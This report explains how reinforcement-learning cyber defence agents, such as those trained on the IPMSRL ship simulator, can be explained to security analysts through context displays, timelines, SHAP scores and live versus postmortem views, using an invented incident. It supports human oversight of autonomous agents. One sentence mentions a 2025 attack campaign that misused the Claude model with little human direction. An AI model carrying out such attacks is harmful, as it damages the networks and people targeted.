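# Explaining automated cyber defence to security analysts: step-by-step and postmortem views

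## Automated defenders and the analysts who answer for them

Automated cyber defence is software that decides how to respond to an attack on a computer network and carries out the response without waiting for a person. It may disconnect an infected machine from others on the network, remove the attacker's code or bring the machine back into service. A program that observes a network and chooses defensive actions itself is called an agent, and the steps it takes to limit an attack or repair the damage are called remedial actions. People remain responsible for what an agent does, so if it takes a server offline, a security analyst has to establish what happened, decide whether to reverse it, and account for it to whoever depends on the server.

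The analyst may need an explanation at different moments. A step-by-step view covers one round of observation and action at a time, live or in replay. A postmortem view covers the whole incident once it has ended.

### What a security operations centre does

Many organisations monitor their networks from a security operations centre (SOC), which MITRE's handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A SOC works from logs, and its central tool is usually a security information and event management system (SIEM). David S explains in *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a SIEM collects logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts triage the alerts, deciding which to pursue and which to dismiss. Engineers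 maintain the tools, managers run the team, and some centres also employ threat intelligence staff who study attackers.

Organisations differ in who takes over once an alert turns out to be a real attack. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, Crowley (2026) found that some centres have their own response team, some move SOC staff and colleagues from elsewhere into response roles when an incident breaks, and some leave response to a separate unit. Centres also often pay outside firms to monitor out of hours or do the first round of triage. The person who first notices an agent's action may therefore be a contractor on a night shift, and David S warns that external analysts may not know a system's architecture.

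That knowledge is part of what security staff call context: the network, the alerts, the attack so far and what each machine is for. MITRE says a SOC needs context for its own actions as much as for the data it collects. It advises SOCs to learn which systems are critical, how they connect and how people normally use them. MITRE's handbook also recommends a charter, signed by senior executives, that gives the SOC authority to act. An agent that isolates machines is using that authority, which is one practical reason its supervisors must be able to account for its actions.

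### Detecting an attack and responding to it

Automated response goes beyond detecting that something is wrong and changes the network. Machine learning has long been used for detection, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) excludes intrusion detection from its definition of the field because detection involves no automated response. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had largely neglected autonomy for action. Its example is HermeticWiper, malware that Russia released against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed the code and provided signatures to identify it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month into the war.

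Mistakes also do more harm in response than in detection. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but a false containment stops a working machine. A response usually takes several moves, so its quality depends on their order. Vyas and colleagues distinguish single-step methods, which account only for the short-term outcome, from sequential ones, which account for both short-term and long-term effects.

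Plenty of response automation already exists as playbooks, which are fixed rules that trigger fixed actions. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) argues that playbooks scale badly and take little account of the mission a network supports. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led much of the UK's research into autonomous cyber defence, so it has an interest in that argument. Playbooks have a large advantage for the analyst because anyone can open one and read the rule that fired.

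### A learning defender on a ship

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. One example comes from the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) built a simulator called IPMSRL, which models the control system that a ship's crew use to monitor and run its machinery. The simulator includes only two subsystems, propulsion and chilled water. Most of the team came from the engineering company BMT, which also worked with Mind Foundry to build a prototype display for explaining agents trained this way.

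The simulated attacker starts on a non-critical machine, advances through up to twelve attack stages and spreads to neighbouring machines. All infected machines can advance or spread the infection in the same time step, so a slow defence soon faces several problems at once.

A time step is one round of observation and action, and it runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation, made up of alerts about individual machines and whatever it learned when it last acted on one.
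2. Its policy, a neural network, turns the observation into a choice of action and machine. The actions are contain (isolate the machine, which also puts it out of operation), eradicate (clean off the infection), recover (return it to service) and wait.
3. The simulator applies the action, moves the attack forward and returns a reward with a new observation.

The sequence repeats until the episode ends, after at most 50 steps. The terms "contain", "eradicate" and "recover" come from an incident handling guide by the US standards body NIST, which has since replaced it with a new revision (NIST, 2025).

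Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of a running total,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one future time step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In IPMSRL the defenders earn +1 for a win, meaning that no machine is still infected or contained, and −1 if the attacker infects critical equipment. A draw at the time limit earns nothing. Smaller penalties apply along the way, for instance when a machine is contained without being infected, or when an agent leaves an infection until it has grown severe. These details shape behaviour a good deal. When Wilson and colleagues rewarded only the state of the network, the agents won almost every episode but took about ten steps over it. With the outcome and the cost of each action added to the reward, they needed 3.18.

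Two agents defend the ship together, each with its own policy and its own view of the network. In the better-performing version they share a critic, a neural network that estimates the sum of future rewards and helps improve both policies during training. This pair reached a perfect mean outcome after 800,000 time steps of training, whereas agents with separate critics had reached 0.966 after a million. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the agents also fell into different roles, one mostly containing machines and the other mostly cleaning them. Nobody had programmed these roles, so an analyst would not find them in a design document.

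### Why its actions are hard to read

An agent of this kind works from partial evidence. An alert in IPMSRL shows the state of an infection at one moment, and no more information about that machine arrives until it raises another alert or an agent acts on it. Acting on a machine reveals its true condition, but only to the agent that acted. The two agents can therefore have different information about the same network, and the analyst's alert screen may differ from both.

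Wilson and colleagues tested how missing alerts affect the agents by varying the probability that an alert gets through. Episodes lasted 3.3 steps on average when every alert arrived and 23 when half did. With no alerts, nearly every episode ran on until it ended in a draw. The agents still won more than 97.5% of episodes with three quarters of the alerts. The policy has presumably learned to act on patterns as well as explicit warnings, which is useful on a ship but makes a particular action harder to justify.

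*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, a follow-up by Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), helps assess whether the awkwardness is worth it by comparing trained single agents with a defender that follows seven readable rules. With perfect alerts the two were nearly level, with mean rewards of 0.977 for the trained agent and 0.988 for the rules. In a middle setting, the rules scored 0.883 and the trained agent 0.104. The hardest setting had false alerts, missed alerts, delays of up to two steps and remedial actions that failed a quarter of the time. There the rules scored −1.895 and an agent with ordinary training scored −2.791, while an agent trained on gradually harder versions of the task, with invalid actions blocked, scored 0.137.

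When alerts are reliable, a defender that anyone can understand is good enough. The learned policy is worth using when the evidence is poor, which is also when analysts have the least information to check its decisions against. These findings come from agents tested against a simulated attacker on a simplified model of a real ship, and no analysts judged the responses.

Automated defenders may also act faster than people can follow, which is why Lohn and colleagues list logging decisions and their rationale among the requirements for a trustworthy system. Analysts will often see an action only after it has taken effect. The current alerts alone may not explain it, because the policy is optimised for the running total G, and losing a machine now can be the better choice if it prevents a larger loss five steps later. Analysts also have no written rule to consult, because the policy is encoded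 in the weights of a neural network. Frazer-Nash lists the explainability of such "black box models" first among the challenges for AI in cyber defence.

### Automated response in 2026

In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues could find no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. By early 2025, according to Frazer-Nash, BMT and Dstl had moved trained maritime response and recovery agents from the simulator to a physical stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. Frazer-Nash believed this was a world first for military industrial control systems. ARCD ended in March 2025. Its two-year successor focuses on situational awareness for human users or future teams of people and AI, according to Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025).

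Ordinary security teams have moved faster, with different tools. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 39% of practitioners reported using AI for automated incident response, and 37% were confident in its incident response decisions without human involvement. Yet only 7% of organisations using AI for security called their deployment fully autonomous. The tools named most often were Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, so much of this use probably involves language models assisting a person who still makes or approves the decision. About two thirds of respondents said that AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and the most cited challenge, at 40%, was transparency and trust in AI decisions. Respondents were describing AI in their own workplaces, not judging particular responses or explanations.

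Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Crowley worries about polished output that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge.

Agents built on language models are now entering response work too. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) report that most autonomous defence research still relies on reinforcement learning. They find that agents trained this way are good at quick tactical choices, such as what to contain, but weak at reasoning about context or coping with unfamiliar networks. Language models have broad knowledge that can help with those weaknesses, and they can explain their actions in plain English, though a fluent explanation may not be the real reason for an action. ARCD moved language-model agents that needed no task-specific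 training into its more mature research stream. For SOCs that adopt agents, the SANS Institute expects the software to carry out more of the work while people approve high-stakes actions and verify important results.

Attackers' use of automation also pushes defenders to automate. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a largely self-directed attack campaign that misused its Claude model, and Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that defenders must now react to attacks that run at the speed of a language model. Analysts who have to approve every containment may then be too late, while those who approve none will have to work backwards from what the defensive agents did.

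### An invented incident

The incident below is an invented running example that uses the ship and remedial actions from IPMSRL. The network has a workstation W, a file server S, a propulsion controller P and a chilled-water controller C. Two agents, A and B, defend the network.

| Time step | What happens | Machines that have raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W raises an alert | W |
| 2 | A contains W | W |
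| 3 | S raises an alert | W, S |
| 4 | B cleans S, but the attacker has already reached P unseen | W, S |
| 5 | A contains P, although P has raised no alert | W, S |
| 6 | B cleans P | W, S |
| 7 | A restores P | W, S |

The example simplifies the simulator by showing one event per time step, whereas IPMSRL lets each agent act in every step. It also lets an agent contain P and C, whereas IPMSRL does not let agents contain critical equipment, only recover it or wait. Neither agent acts on C, and W is still isolated when the table ends, so the defenders have not yet won under the simulator's rules.

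An analyst would question the action at step 5. Containing P takes a propulsion controller out of operation, possibly while the ship is under way, and nothing on the alert screen points to P. The rule-based defender of Wilson and colleagues would not have contained P, because it contains only machines with an alert. It would probably have gone back to clean W. If P had been healthy, A would have stopped a working controller unnecessarily and incurred a penalty under IPMSRL's reward scheme.

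P was in fact infected, and A's record would show this from step 5 onwards, because acting on a machine reveals its true condition. But A received this information as a result of containing P, so it cannot have been the reason for the action. An analyst who sees "P: infected" beside the action in the log could easily mistake it for the reason.

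## Showing the situation and the agent's actions

Before asking why agent A contained the propulsion controller P, an analyst needs to know which machines the attacker had reached, which of them connect to P, what the two agents had already done, and what the ship loses while P is offline. When BMT and Mind Foundry built their prototype for ARCD, they set out to display an agent's reasons but had to widen the work considerably to display the situation as well.

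### The BMT and Mind Foundry prototype

The five-month study was nearing its end in October 2023. A newsletter from that month, Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1* (2023), describes the original plan for a dashboard of the "minimum viable visualisations" that a user would need in order to see which features an agent was attending to when it chose an action. A feature is one item in the agent's observation, such as whether a particular machine has raised an alert.

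The team considered three families of technique. Feature importance methods score how much each input mattered to a decision. A second family explains a decision by referring to the agent's training or to the model of states, actions and rewards it was trained on. Policy-level methods describe how the agent behaves in general. In its literature review, the team also found that machine learning researchers can work with abstract mathematical output, whereas analysts need an interface, usually one built for their job. The team therefore treated the algorithm and the display as separate design problems.

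The scope then grew. Frazer-Nash says in the programme's closing newsletter that the team realised it could not convey the "why" of an agent's action without first breaking down the "what, when, where and how". "What" covered both what had happened and what the agents had done about it.

The result was a proof of concept for incident responders and managers. The conference poster *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes displays that let a user follow a scenario's history and the agents' actions on a network diagram. The team grouped these displays into step-by-step and postmortem views. Revell, who led the strand of ARCD that included the study, notes that the two views need different design considerations. The poster lists scenario replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition as ways to explain why the agents acted as they did.

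### What participants could use

BMT and Mind Foundry then showed the prototype to people Frazer-Nash calls "cyber stakeholders" and evaluated how much the explanations helped them say why the agents had taken particular remedial actions. The participants were therefore judging the agents' responses, which very little research has asked people to do.

Participants could use the contextual information to work out an explanation. Revell makes this a design rule, requiring visuals of "Context and Remedial Actions" to support the methods that supply the "why". This is encouraging, but a participant who works out a sensible reason from the network and the alerts has not necessarily found the agent's reason. For example, "A contained P because S had probably infected it" is a good explanation of step 5 even if the alert from S had no effect on the policy's output. Frazer-Nash does not mention checking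 participants' reasoning against the policy.

Participants had more trouble with SHAP scores, which measure how far each input raised or lowered a model's output. They found negative scores difficult to interpret. Frazer-Nash does not say why, but one likely cause is that a negative score describes evidence that the agent overrode. Suppose the display for step 5 gives "no alert from P" a negative score for the action "contain P". This means that the lack of an alert counted against containing P, but other inputs outweighed it. A tired analyst could easily take the minus sign to mean that P was in a bad state, or that the input did not matter.

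Participants also wanted a higher-level explanation. The public account again gives no further detail, but the reason is probably that analysts given a list of scored inputs have to work out the action's purpose themselves. That purpose might be something like "cut the attacker off from propulsion before cleaning up the rest".

Participants generally responded better when the displayed features matched their own mental model of what might influence a remedial action. They also found it more important to know why an agent had acted when they disagreed with what it did. These findings conflict because disagreement is most likely when the agent has acted on something the analyst would not have considered, and a faithful explanation will then show unfamiliar features and be less well received. A design team that aimed for approval could end up with displays that people like in easy cases but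 find least welcome when they disagree with the agent, which is when the explanation matters most. Revell sees some value in unfamiliar features, because one that is neither expected nor evidently wrong may point to a defensive strategy that people have not thought of.

The team concluded that explanations must be role-based, relevant to the operation or mission, and timely. Timeliness matters most while an attack is still running. A study from another field, about an agent that docks a ship, gives a clearer example of role-based design. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) displays the same feature scores differently for two users. The developer wants to verify the model and find edge cases. The seafarer has to decide whether to step in before an accident, and for that display the researchers compress the agent's raw inputs into a smaller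 set.

BMT and Mind Foundry found the same division by accident. Their explanations proved very useful to the software developers who debug and assure the agents, although the prototype was not built for them. Developers are comfortable with signed scores on raw inputs, so a display that works well for them may not be readable to an incident responder.

### How far the evidence reaches

The two short public summaries of the study don't give the number of participants, a breakdown of their jobs, the tasks or the measures. The 2023 poster describes the evaluation behind its claim about context as "anecdotal and user-based". It also states that the techniques can be given to analysts for real investigations, whereas the closing newsletter says that the concept needs further work before deployment on real autonomous systems.

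Neither summary reports showing the same explanation with and without the context visuals, so "required" is the team's judgement after watching people use the prototype. The summaries also don't report a direct comparison of the step-by-step and postmortem views. Revell warns that an evaluation has to separate the quality of the agent from the quality of the explanation, but without the measures, nobody outside the project can tell whether this one did.

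No fuller report seems to be public. BMT's web page about its ship simulator, *IPMSRL*, covers attack scenarios and agent training but does not mention the explanation study. Later ARCD work might have filled the gap. Tulpa, a company in the programme, interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what they would need from an autonomous defender. Frazer-Nash wrote in May 2025 that military users had evaluated prototypes for teams of people and machines, but it gave no results.

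The study supports the modest claim that people who handle cyber incidents, when shown what a learned defender did, used the surrounding situation and struggled with raw scores. It does not establish how many did so, how often, or how badly they struggled.

### A working definition of context and remedial actions

Revell puts "Context and Remedial Actions" in quotation marks but does not define it. The five questions and the descriptions of the prototype support an interpretation, though BMT may have meant something narrower. On this interpretation, context visuals show everything that security staff count as context, at the time the agent acted. Remedial-action visuals show which agent did what to which machine, in what order and with what result.

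The table matches the five questions to visual forms. The meanings of "what" and "why" come from the ARCD summaries, and everything else in the table is part of the same interpretation.

| Question | What the analyst wants to know | Forms that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What | What the attacker did, and what the agents have done about it | Alert table, record of actions |
| When | In what order, and how long each machine was infected or offline | Timeline |
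| Where | Which machines, and what they connect to | Network diagram |
| How | By what route the attack spread, and by what steps the agents stopped it | Network diagram and timeline together |
| Why | Why the agent chose this action | Scenario replay, SHAP scores, reward decomposition |

A display can show the situation as it stood when the agent acted at step 5 only if it was recorded at the time, including which alerts had not yet arrived. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules for when a security centre may let agents act alone. One condition is that people can reconstruct each action from evidence, which under the proposed scheme requires logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The context display would use the same logs.

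The five questions also leave out what will happen next. Research on situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them, commonly uses three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. "What", "when" and "where" belong to perception, and "why" and "how" mostly to comprehension. An analyst deciding whether to put P back into service also needs projection, because the decision depends on what the attacker could do once P is reachable again.

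Jiang, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in existing tools when they reviewed 54 papers from 2003 to 2020 for *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations*. Fifty of the papers offered visuals for perception, 29 for comprehension and 10 for projection. Threats were the most common subject, shown in 30 papers, while 10 showed response plans and 9 showed the impact of an incident. The response plans were options for a person to choose from. None of the review's eight categories of information covers actions that software has already taken, so designers of remedial-action visuals have few examples to follow.

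They also have little proof that the existing designs work. Of the 54 papers, 28 supported their design with only a demonstration or toy example, and another five offered no evidence. Four described visuals in industrial use.

### Network diagrams and alert tables

A network diagram shows machines as dots and connections as lines, so an analyst can see where each machine sits in the network and which machines an infection could reach next. It is the natural base for displaying containment, since containing a machine amounts to cutting its connections.

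A network diagram works less well as the network grows. *Using the Value of Information (VoI) Metric to Improve Sensemaking* (2018) summarises a 2005 experiment by Ware and Bobrow, in which people could answer questions about diagrams of fewer than a hundred nodes, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the diagrams got larger. Highlighting a small group of nodes helped, because people notice a highlight before they start searching deliberately. This problem probably never arose with the BMT prototype if it drew on the company's small ship simulator, but it certainly would with an office network of several thousand machines.

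*Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes a commercial tool whose diagram links users to the resources on which they have triggered alerts. Finding a particular node in such a diagram is often laborious. As a partial remedy, the tool can also arrange the nodes in rows and columns, by type and in alphabetical order. Filters narrow the view to one user, period or security policy, and hovering over a node highlights its neighbours. For an agent's action, the obvious filter would show only the machine it acted on, that machine's neighbours, and any other machine whose alerts influenced the decision.

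Another idea is to show the network in three dimensions. Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity* with 22 Norwegian cyber cadets, who worked in pairs on data from a NATO defence exercise. One group wore headsets that displayed the 3D network in the room, with up to 958 nodes and groups in view. The other group used a flat graph on a screen and a schematic on paper. One member of each pair learned the layout and explained it to the other, and then both looked for the machines attacking the defended network.

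The headset group had better situational awareness and found communication less demanding. The flat group was better at picking out the correct layout from four drawings, but the drawings were also flat, which favoured that group. When the cadets had to choose one of four responses, including cutting off selected parts of the network, the groups did not differ. The researchers suggest the small sample and the cadets' shared training as possible reasons. The displays also differed in detail, since the flat one gave exact traffic counts and the headset showed only brighter or dimmer lines. Still, the result is a warning that people can understand a situation better and make the same decisions as before. The cadets were choosing their own responses and were not asked to assess an agent's.

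The older alternative to the diagram is the alert table, which has one row per alert. It shows precisely what happened, and it is easier to use than a diagram when there is a lot of data because an analyst can sort and filter it. It does not show how machines connect or how an attack spreads. When the response is automated, it can also omit a machine that an agent has just acted on, because a machine that has raised no alert has no row. This happens at step 5, when A acts on P.

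Direct comparisons of visual and text-based tools have had mixed results. In *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*, 18 professional analysts responded to intrusion detection alerts more accurately with a graph of related alerts than with a conventional table. *An Evaluation of Visual and Textual Network Analysis Tools* reports that people examining recorded network traffic were more accurate on well-defined tasks and made more discoveries on open-ended ones with a visual tool than with a table-based one, and clearly preferred the visual tool. This is probably the Goodall experiment that the *Nimble* paper summarises, whose participants were novices. But in a third comparison, by Thompson and colleagues, people generally performed better on an intrusion detection task with command-line tools than with a visual one.

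On balance, diagrams are better than tables for seeing how alerts relate, but the table is still worth keeping because experienced analysts know their text tools well and can get exact answers from them quickly. A sensible display links the two, so that selecting P in the diagram filters the table to P and its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues found that only one of the 54 papers mentioned linking views in this way.

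### Timelines and records of action

A timeline shows when events happened and in what order. If each machine has its own row, it also shows how long a machine stayed infected or out of service. This matters more for a sequential decision-maker than for a fixed rule, because the reason for an action often lies several steps back.

Analysts who lack a timeline build one by hand. In the user study in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024), one participant described searching old tickets for a machine, then going through log portals to piece together its history and connect the alerts. The researchers showed participants attack graphs, diagrams of an attacker's likely path built from alerts. Participants compared them favourably with their own tools, chiefly for their information about time. One said they resembled the graphs in an existing Microsoft product but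 gave much more detail on time frames, and another said that ticket searches cannot readily produce a timeline of the attacker's actions. A participant also described the danger of dismissing a mild alert without realising that the next step in the graph would be serious. These are practitioners' opinions about displays of attacks, given after a demonstration. The study did not time or score participants' use of the graphs against another tool, and it did not involve a defensive agent.

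Timelines run out of room on a large network because a row for every machine soon fills several screens. Jiang and colleagues also note that adding historical data makes a layered display harder to read for trends. Showing only the machines that raised an alert would be the usual way to save space, but it would leave out P. An agent's timeline therefore has to keep every machine that raised an alert and every machine that an agent touched. The review also found only eight papers whose displays let users step back through history, for example by replaying events, so the step-by-step view in the BMT prototype was unusual.

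A per-machine record lists or plots everything the agents did to one machine over an episode. Revell's poster includes two such charts, one of all the actions on a single node and one of all the "repair" actions on another. However, the poster covers several projects, and the charts may belong to a neighbouring one that analysed an agent's neurons. A per-machine record shows patterns that aren't visible in any single step. For example, if an agent cleans the same server four times in twenty steps, it is either facing a persistent attacker or failing to close the route back in, and an analyst would want to know which.

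With two agents, the record should combine their actions. A similar problem arose in the docking study, where pairs of the agent's outputs control the same motor. The researchers could not understand the ship's behaviour by examining cooperating actions one at a time. On the invented ship, if each agent had a separate page, A's page would show it isolating a propulsion controller and releasing it two steps later for no visible reason, because B did the cleaning in between.

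Nobody appears to have tested action records against any other form with security staff, so the case for them rests on the BMT finding and common sense. The records are easy to make and hard to misread. On a large network most of the grid is empty, so hiding the untouched machines loses little information.

There is some evidence from outside security that showing an agent's behaviour helps users. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that shows a reinforcement learning agent's states, policy and expected future rewards, and lets users ask why it took one action and not another. This visual approach promoted trust and understanding better than a leading text-based method, though the added trust is welcome only if the agent deserves it.

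### What each machine is for

An analyst can fully understand the attack and still not know whether containing P was worth it. That depends on what P does and who needs it at the moment, so the screen has to show mission relevance, as the BMT team demands.

Jiang and colleagues describe several ways to show importance visually. One design makes a machine's dot larger the more the mission depends on it. Another fills the screen with nested rectangles, whose size shows a machine's value to the business and whose colour shows how secure it is. A third draws a business process as a solid area with a hole for each compromised device, sized in proportion to the operational damage. This third design suits automated response particularly well because it could also show contained machines as holes in a different colour, so the analyst could compare the operational damage caused by the attacker and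 the defender.

The display's weak point is the data behind it. An engineer can label everything in an afternoon on a ship with a handful of controllers, but on a large network nobody knows what every machine is for, and the labels go out of date. ARCD funded some work on this by Riskaware, a software company, which built a system that learns from traffic patterns to classify network addresses as critical or non-critical, and another tool that models which missions depend on which machines. Inferred labels can be wrong, so the display should mark them as inferred. Importance also changes with circumstances. Losing propulsion is an inconvenience in harbour but may be an emergency in a narrow channel.

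A display can also mislead analysts by showing information the agent never had. In BMT's simulator, agents' observations don't include whether the ship is under way. If the display shows that the ship is in harbour, the analyst can properly conclude that containing P did little harm, but not that the agent took the ship's location into account. Such context helps people judge an action but doesn't belong in an explanation of why the agent took it. A careful display would mark which items the agent received.

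*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains two policies, one rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. The analyst's screen shows each policy's preferred action, the evidence for and against, a measure of how much the policies disagree, and the projected benefits and drawbacks of each candidate action. If the disagreement passes a threshold, the system stops and hands the decision to a person.

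This is attractive for a case like step 5 because the analyst would see the rejected alternative and its downside beside the chosen action. The design also reduces the situation to a single score between 0 and 1, intended as a go or no-go signal under pressure. Its designers tuned the score on benchmark scenarios with known answers. They say it represents the system's own reliability, not human confidence, so a high score would not show that the analyst had understood the situation.

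### Step 5 without context and with it

The incident on the ship could be shown on two different screens. The first has no context. A line at the top gives the step (5), the agent (A) and the action (contain P). Below it is a bar chart of SHAP scores, which are invented, like the rest of the incident. The longest bar is positive and is for the alert from S. A shorter, negative bar for P is labelled "no alert". The alert table beside the chart has two rows, W and S.

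The analyst can see that a propulsion controller is offline and that the agent's choice had something to do with a file server, but nothing on the screen connects the two. The negative bar seems to confirm that the controller was fine. The analyst might reasonably decide that the agent has made a mistake, and might then put the controller back into service while it is still infected.

The second screen moves the chart to the bottom and gives most of the space to a network diagram. The diagram adds the assumption that, on the invented ship, W connects to S, and S connects to both P and C. The lines to W and P are cut, and a mark on S shows that B has cleaned it. C is grey and labelled "no report", as P was until A acted on it. Silent machines are grey rather than marked with a green tick because alerts go missing, so the lack of an alert doesn't show that a machine is safe.

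A timeline under the diagram has a row for each machine, showing its alerts and the agents' actions on it. A shaded band marks the period when S was known to be infected and still connected to both controllers. P's row is blank until step 5. A strip at the side labels P as propulsion and C as chilled water. It also shows that the ship is under way, with a note that the agents did not receive this information.

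A small panel lists the information each agent had separately. Both agents had the alerts from W and S, but only B had found the true condition of S, by cleaning it. The finding "P: infected" appears under its own heading, "discovered by this action", so that nobody mistakes it for the reason for the action.

The analyst can now explain why P was contained. An infected server had an open connection to P for at least one full step, infections spread along such connections, and the lack of any sign of infection on P was only weak evidence that it was clean. Containing P was disruptive with the ship under way, but it was not arbitrary. Since P proved to be infected, the analyst has good reason to leave it isolated until B has cleaned it.

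A's decision to leave C alone doesn't fit the story, because C was also connected to S and also silent. Perhaps the policy learned in training that attackers target propulsion first, or perhaps it reacted to some detail of the alert from S that no person would think relevant. The diagram and the timeline are consistent with both explanations, so finding out which is right means examining the policy itself.

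## Step-by-step explanations during an incident

At step 5 the attacker is still active and a propulsion controller has just gone offline. The analyst on watch has to decide whether to leave P isolated but has no time to examine agent A's policy, so a live explanation has to help with that decision.

### When an explanation appears and how much it covers

The labels "step-by-step" and "postmortem" combine two differences. The first is timing, or whether the analyst sees the explanation during the incident or after it. The second is scope, or whether the explanation covers one decision or the whole episode. Timing and scope can vary independently, so there are four possible combinations. BMT's team found that the two views need different designs, but either difference could be the cause.

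| | One decision | The episode |
|---|---|---|
| During the incident | A panel at step 5 shows that A has contained P and what this costs the ship | An analyst called in at step 5 reads a summary of events since W's first alert |
| After the incident | An investigator replays the recording and stops at step 5 | A report covers steps 1 to 7 and the loss of propulsion |

A step-by-step view can therefore be a replay, provided it hides later events that would bias the investigator's judgement. A live summary of the episode so far doesn't clearly fit either the step-by-step or the postmortem label, but it would be useful because people often join an incident midway, when a shift changes or a centre calls in extra staff.

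*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines timing by comparing the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event it explains, t_X. The explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X. The same explanation can therefore have different timing relative to different events. If the analyst reads about the containment of P at step 6, the explanation comes after the action but during the incident, so the analyst can still end the containment but can't prevent it.

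The purpose of an explanation also depends on when it is given. According to *XABPs* (2025), which deals with automated business processes, explanations before execution help validate or justify decisions, those during execution support human oversight, and those afterwards help with auditing, debugging and understanding outcomes.

### Endsley's distinction between transparency and explainability

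In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level model of situational awareness, distinguishes transparency from explainable AI, though people often use one name for both. In her account, transparency helps people understand what a system is doing now and will do next, while explainable AI is mainly retrospective and helps people build a mental model. According to conference slides from the National Academies (2019), transparency belongs in the operator's normal interface, whereas explainability concentrates on "why" and is separate from the system's outputs.

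*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) adopts this division. It argues that people in fast-moving situations will mostly decide from the transparent display, and that explanations will mainly improve their mental models for next time. When people have time to read, the display and the explanations may both influence the decision.

The distinction works well for explaining step 5 during the incident. The analyst needs to see that A has isolated P, that P turned out to be infected, what the ship has lost, and what the agents will probably do next. That is enough to justify leaving P isolated. The analyst does not need to know yet whether the alert from S caused A's choice.

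It works less well if P turns out to be healthy. The analyst would then restore P and have to decide whether to let A continue. A can probably continue if it acted on a reasonable suspicion, but if it reacted to a meaningless detail in an alert, it might isolate the chilled-water controller next. A's reason for acting therefore affects a decision the analyst has to make within a step or two.

The boundary is also blurred in content, since the committee's own account of a transparent system includes the reasons, logic or factors behind its behaviour. Endsley's distinction is most useful for deciding when to show an explanation. A short reason that affects the next decision belongs on the live screen, and the fuller account can come later.

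It is difficult to show what a reinforcement learning agent will do next, because the ship's policies choose one action at a time and contain no plan to display. A designer could instead run the policy forward in a simulator. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) does something similar for a ship collision-avoidance system. It simulates the ship and nearby vessels five seconds ahead, reruns the planner, and repeats this until the forecast becomes too unreliable or the planner first departs from its normal course. The supervisor then gets an explanation before the manoeuvre begins. The researchers chose this timing based on expert opinion and ease of implementation, reasoning that a supervisor needs time to absorb an explanation before responding. A cyber attacker is harder to predict than a moving ship, so a forecast of A's actions would probably be useful for only a step or two.

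Contextual information can help people make decisions in real time, even when it doesn't explain the model. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) argues that after-the-fact explanations may not help with real-time decisions, and cites earlier work in which contextual information improved the joint performance of people and AI. A panel outline from the National Academies mentions successful systems with opaque algorithms that give users enough context to judge the solution themselves. Both fit the BMT finding that analysts need to see the situation.

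### What a live view can contain

A live view can show only what people, sensors or agents have reported so far. At step 5, for example, it can show P's true condition only after A has acted. The view should also distinguish an action that A has proposed from one that is under way, complete or failed. Remedial actions can fail, as in the hardest version of BMT's simulator, so a screen that marked P as isolated as soon as A issued the command would sometimes be wrong.

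The analyst also needs to know how the action is expected to disrupt the ship's operations. The critic's estimate of future reward might be 0.6, but that number doesn't describe the effect on the engines. The display has to translate it into which service stops and for how long. In the invented incident, P is out of service for two steps, but nobody knows that at step 5, so the display should give the duration as a range or "unknown". Next to it, the display should show the expected harm from doing nothing, such as the equipment an attacker could damage through P.

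Uncertainty is easy to misread. Suppose the policy gives "contain P" a probability of 0.9. This means that it would choose that action nine times out of ten in the same situation. It doesn't mean that P has a 90% chance of being infected. In a simplified one-step calculation, containing P is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)c,

where p is the probability that P is infected, L is the loss from leaving an infected controller connected, and c is the cost of isolating a healthy one. If L is 1 and c is 0.2, containment pays whenever p is above one in six. A well-trained policy could be almost certain to contain a machine that is probably healthy. An analyst who took 0.9 for the chance of infection would think the evidence much stronger than it was, and might lose confidence in A when P turned out to be clean.

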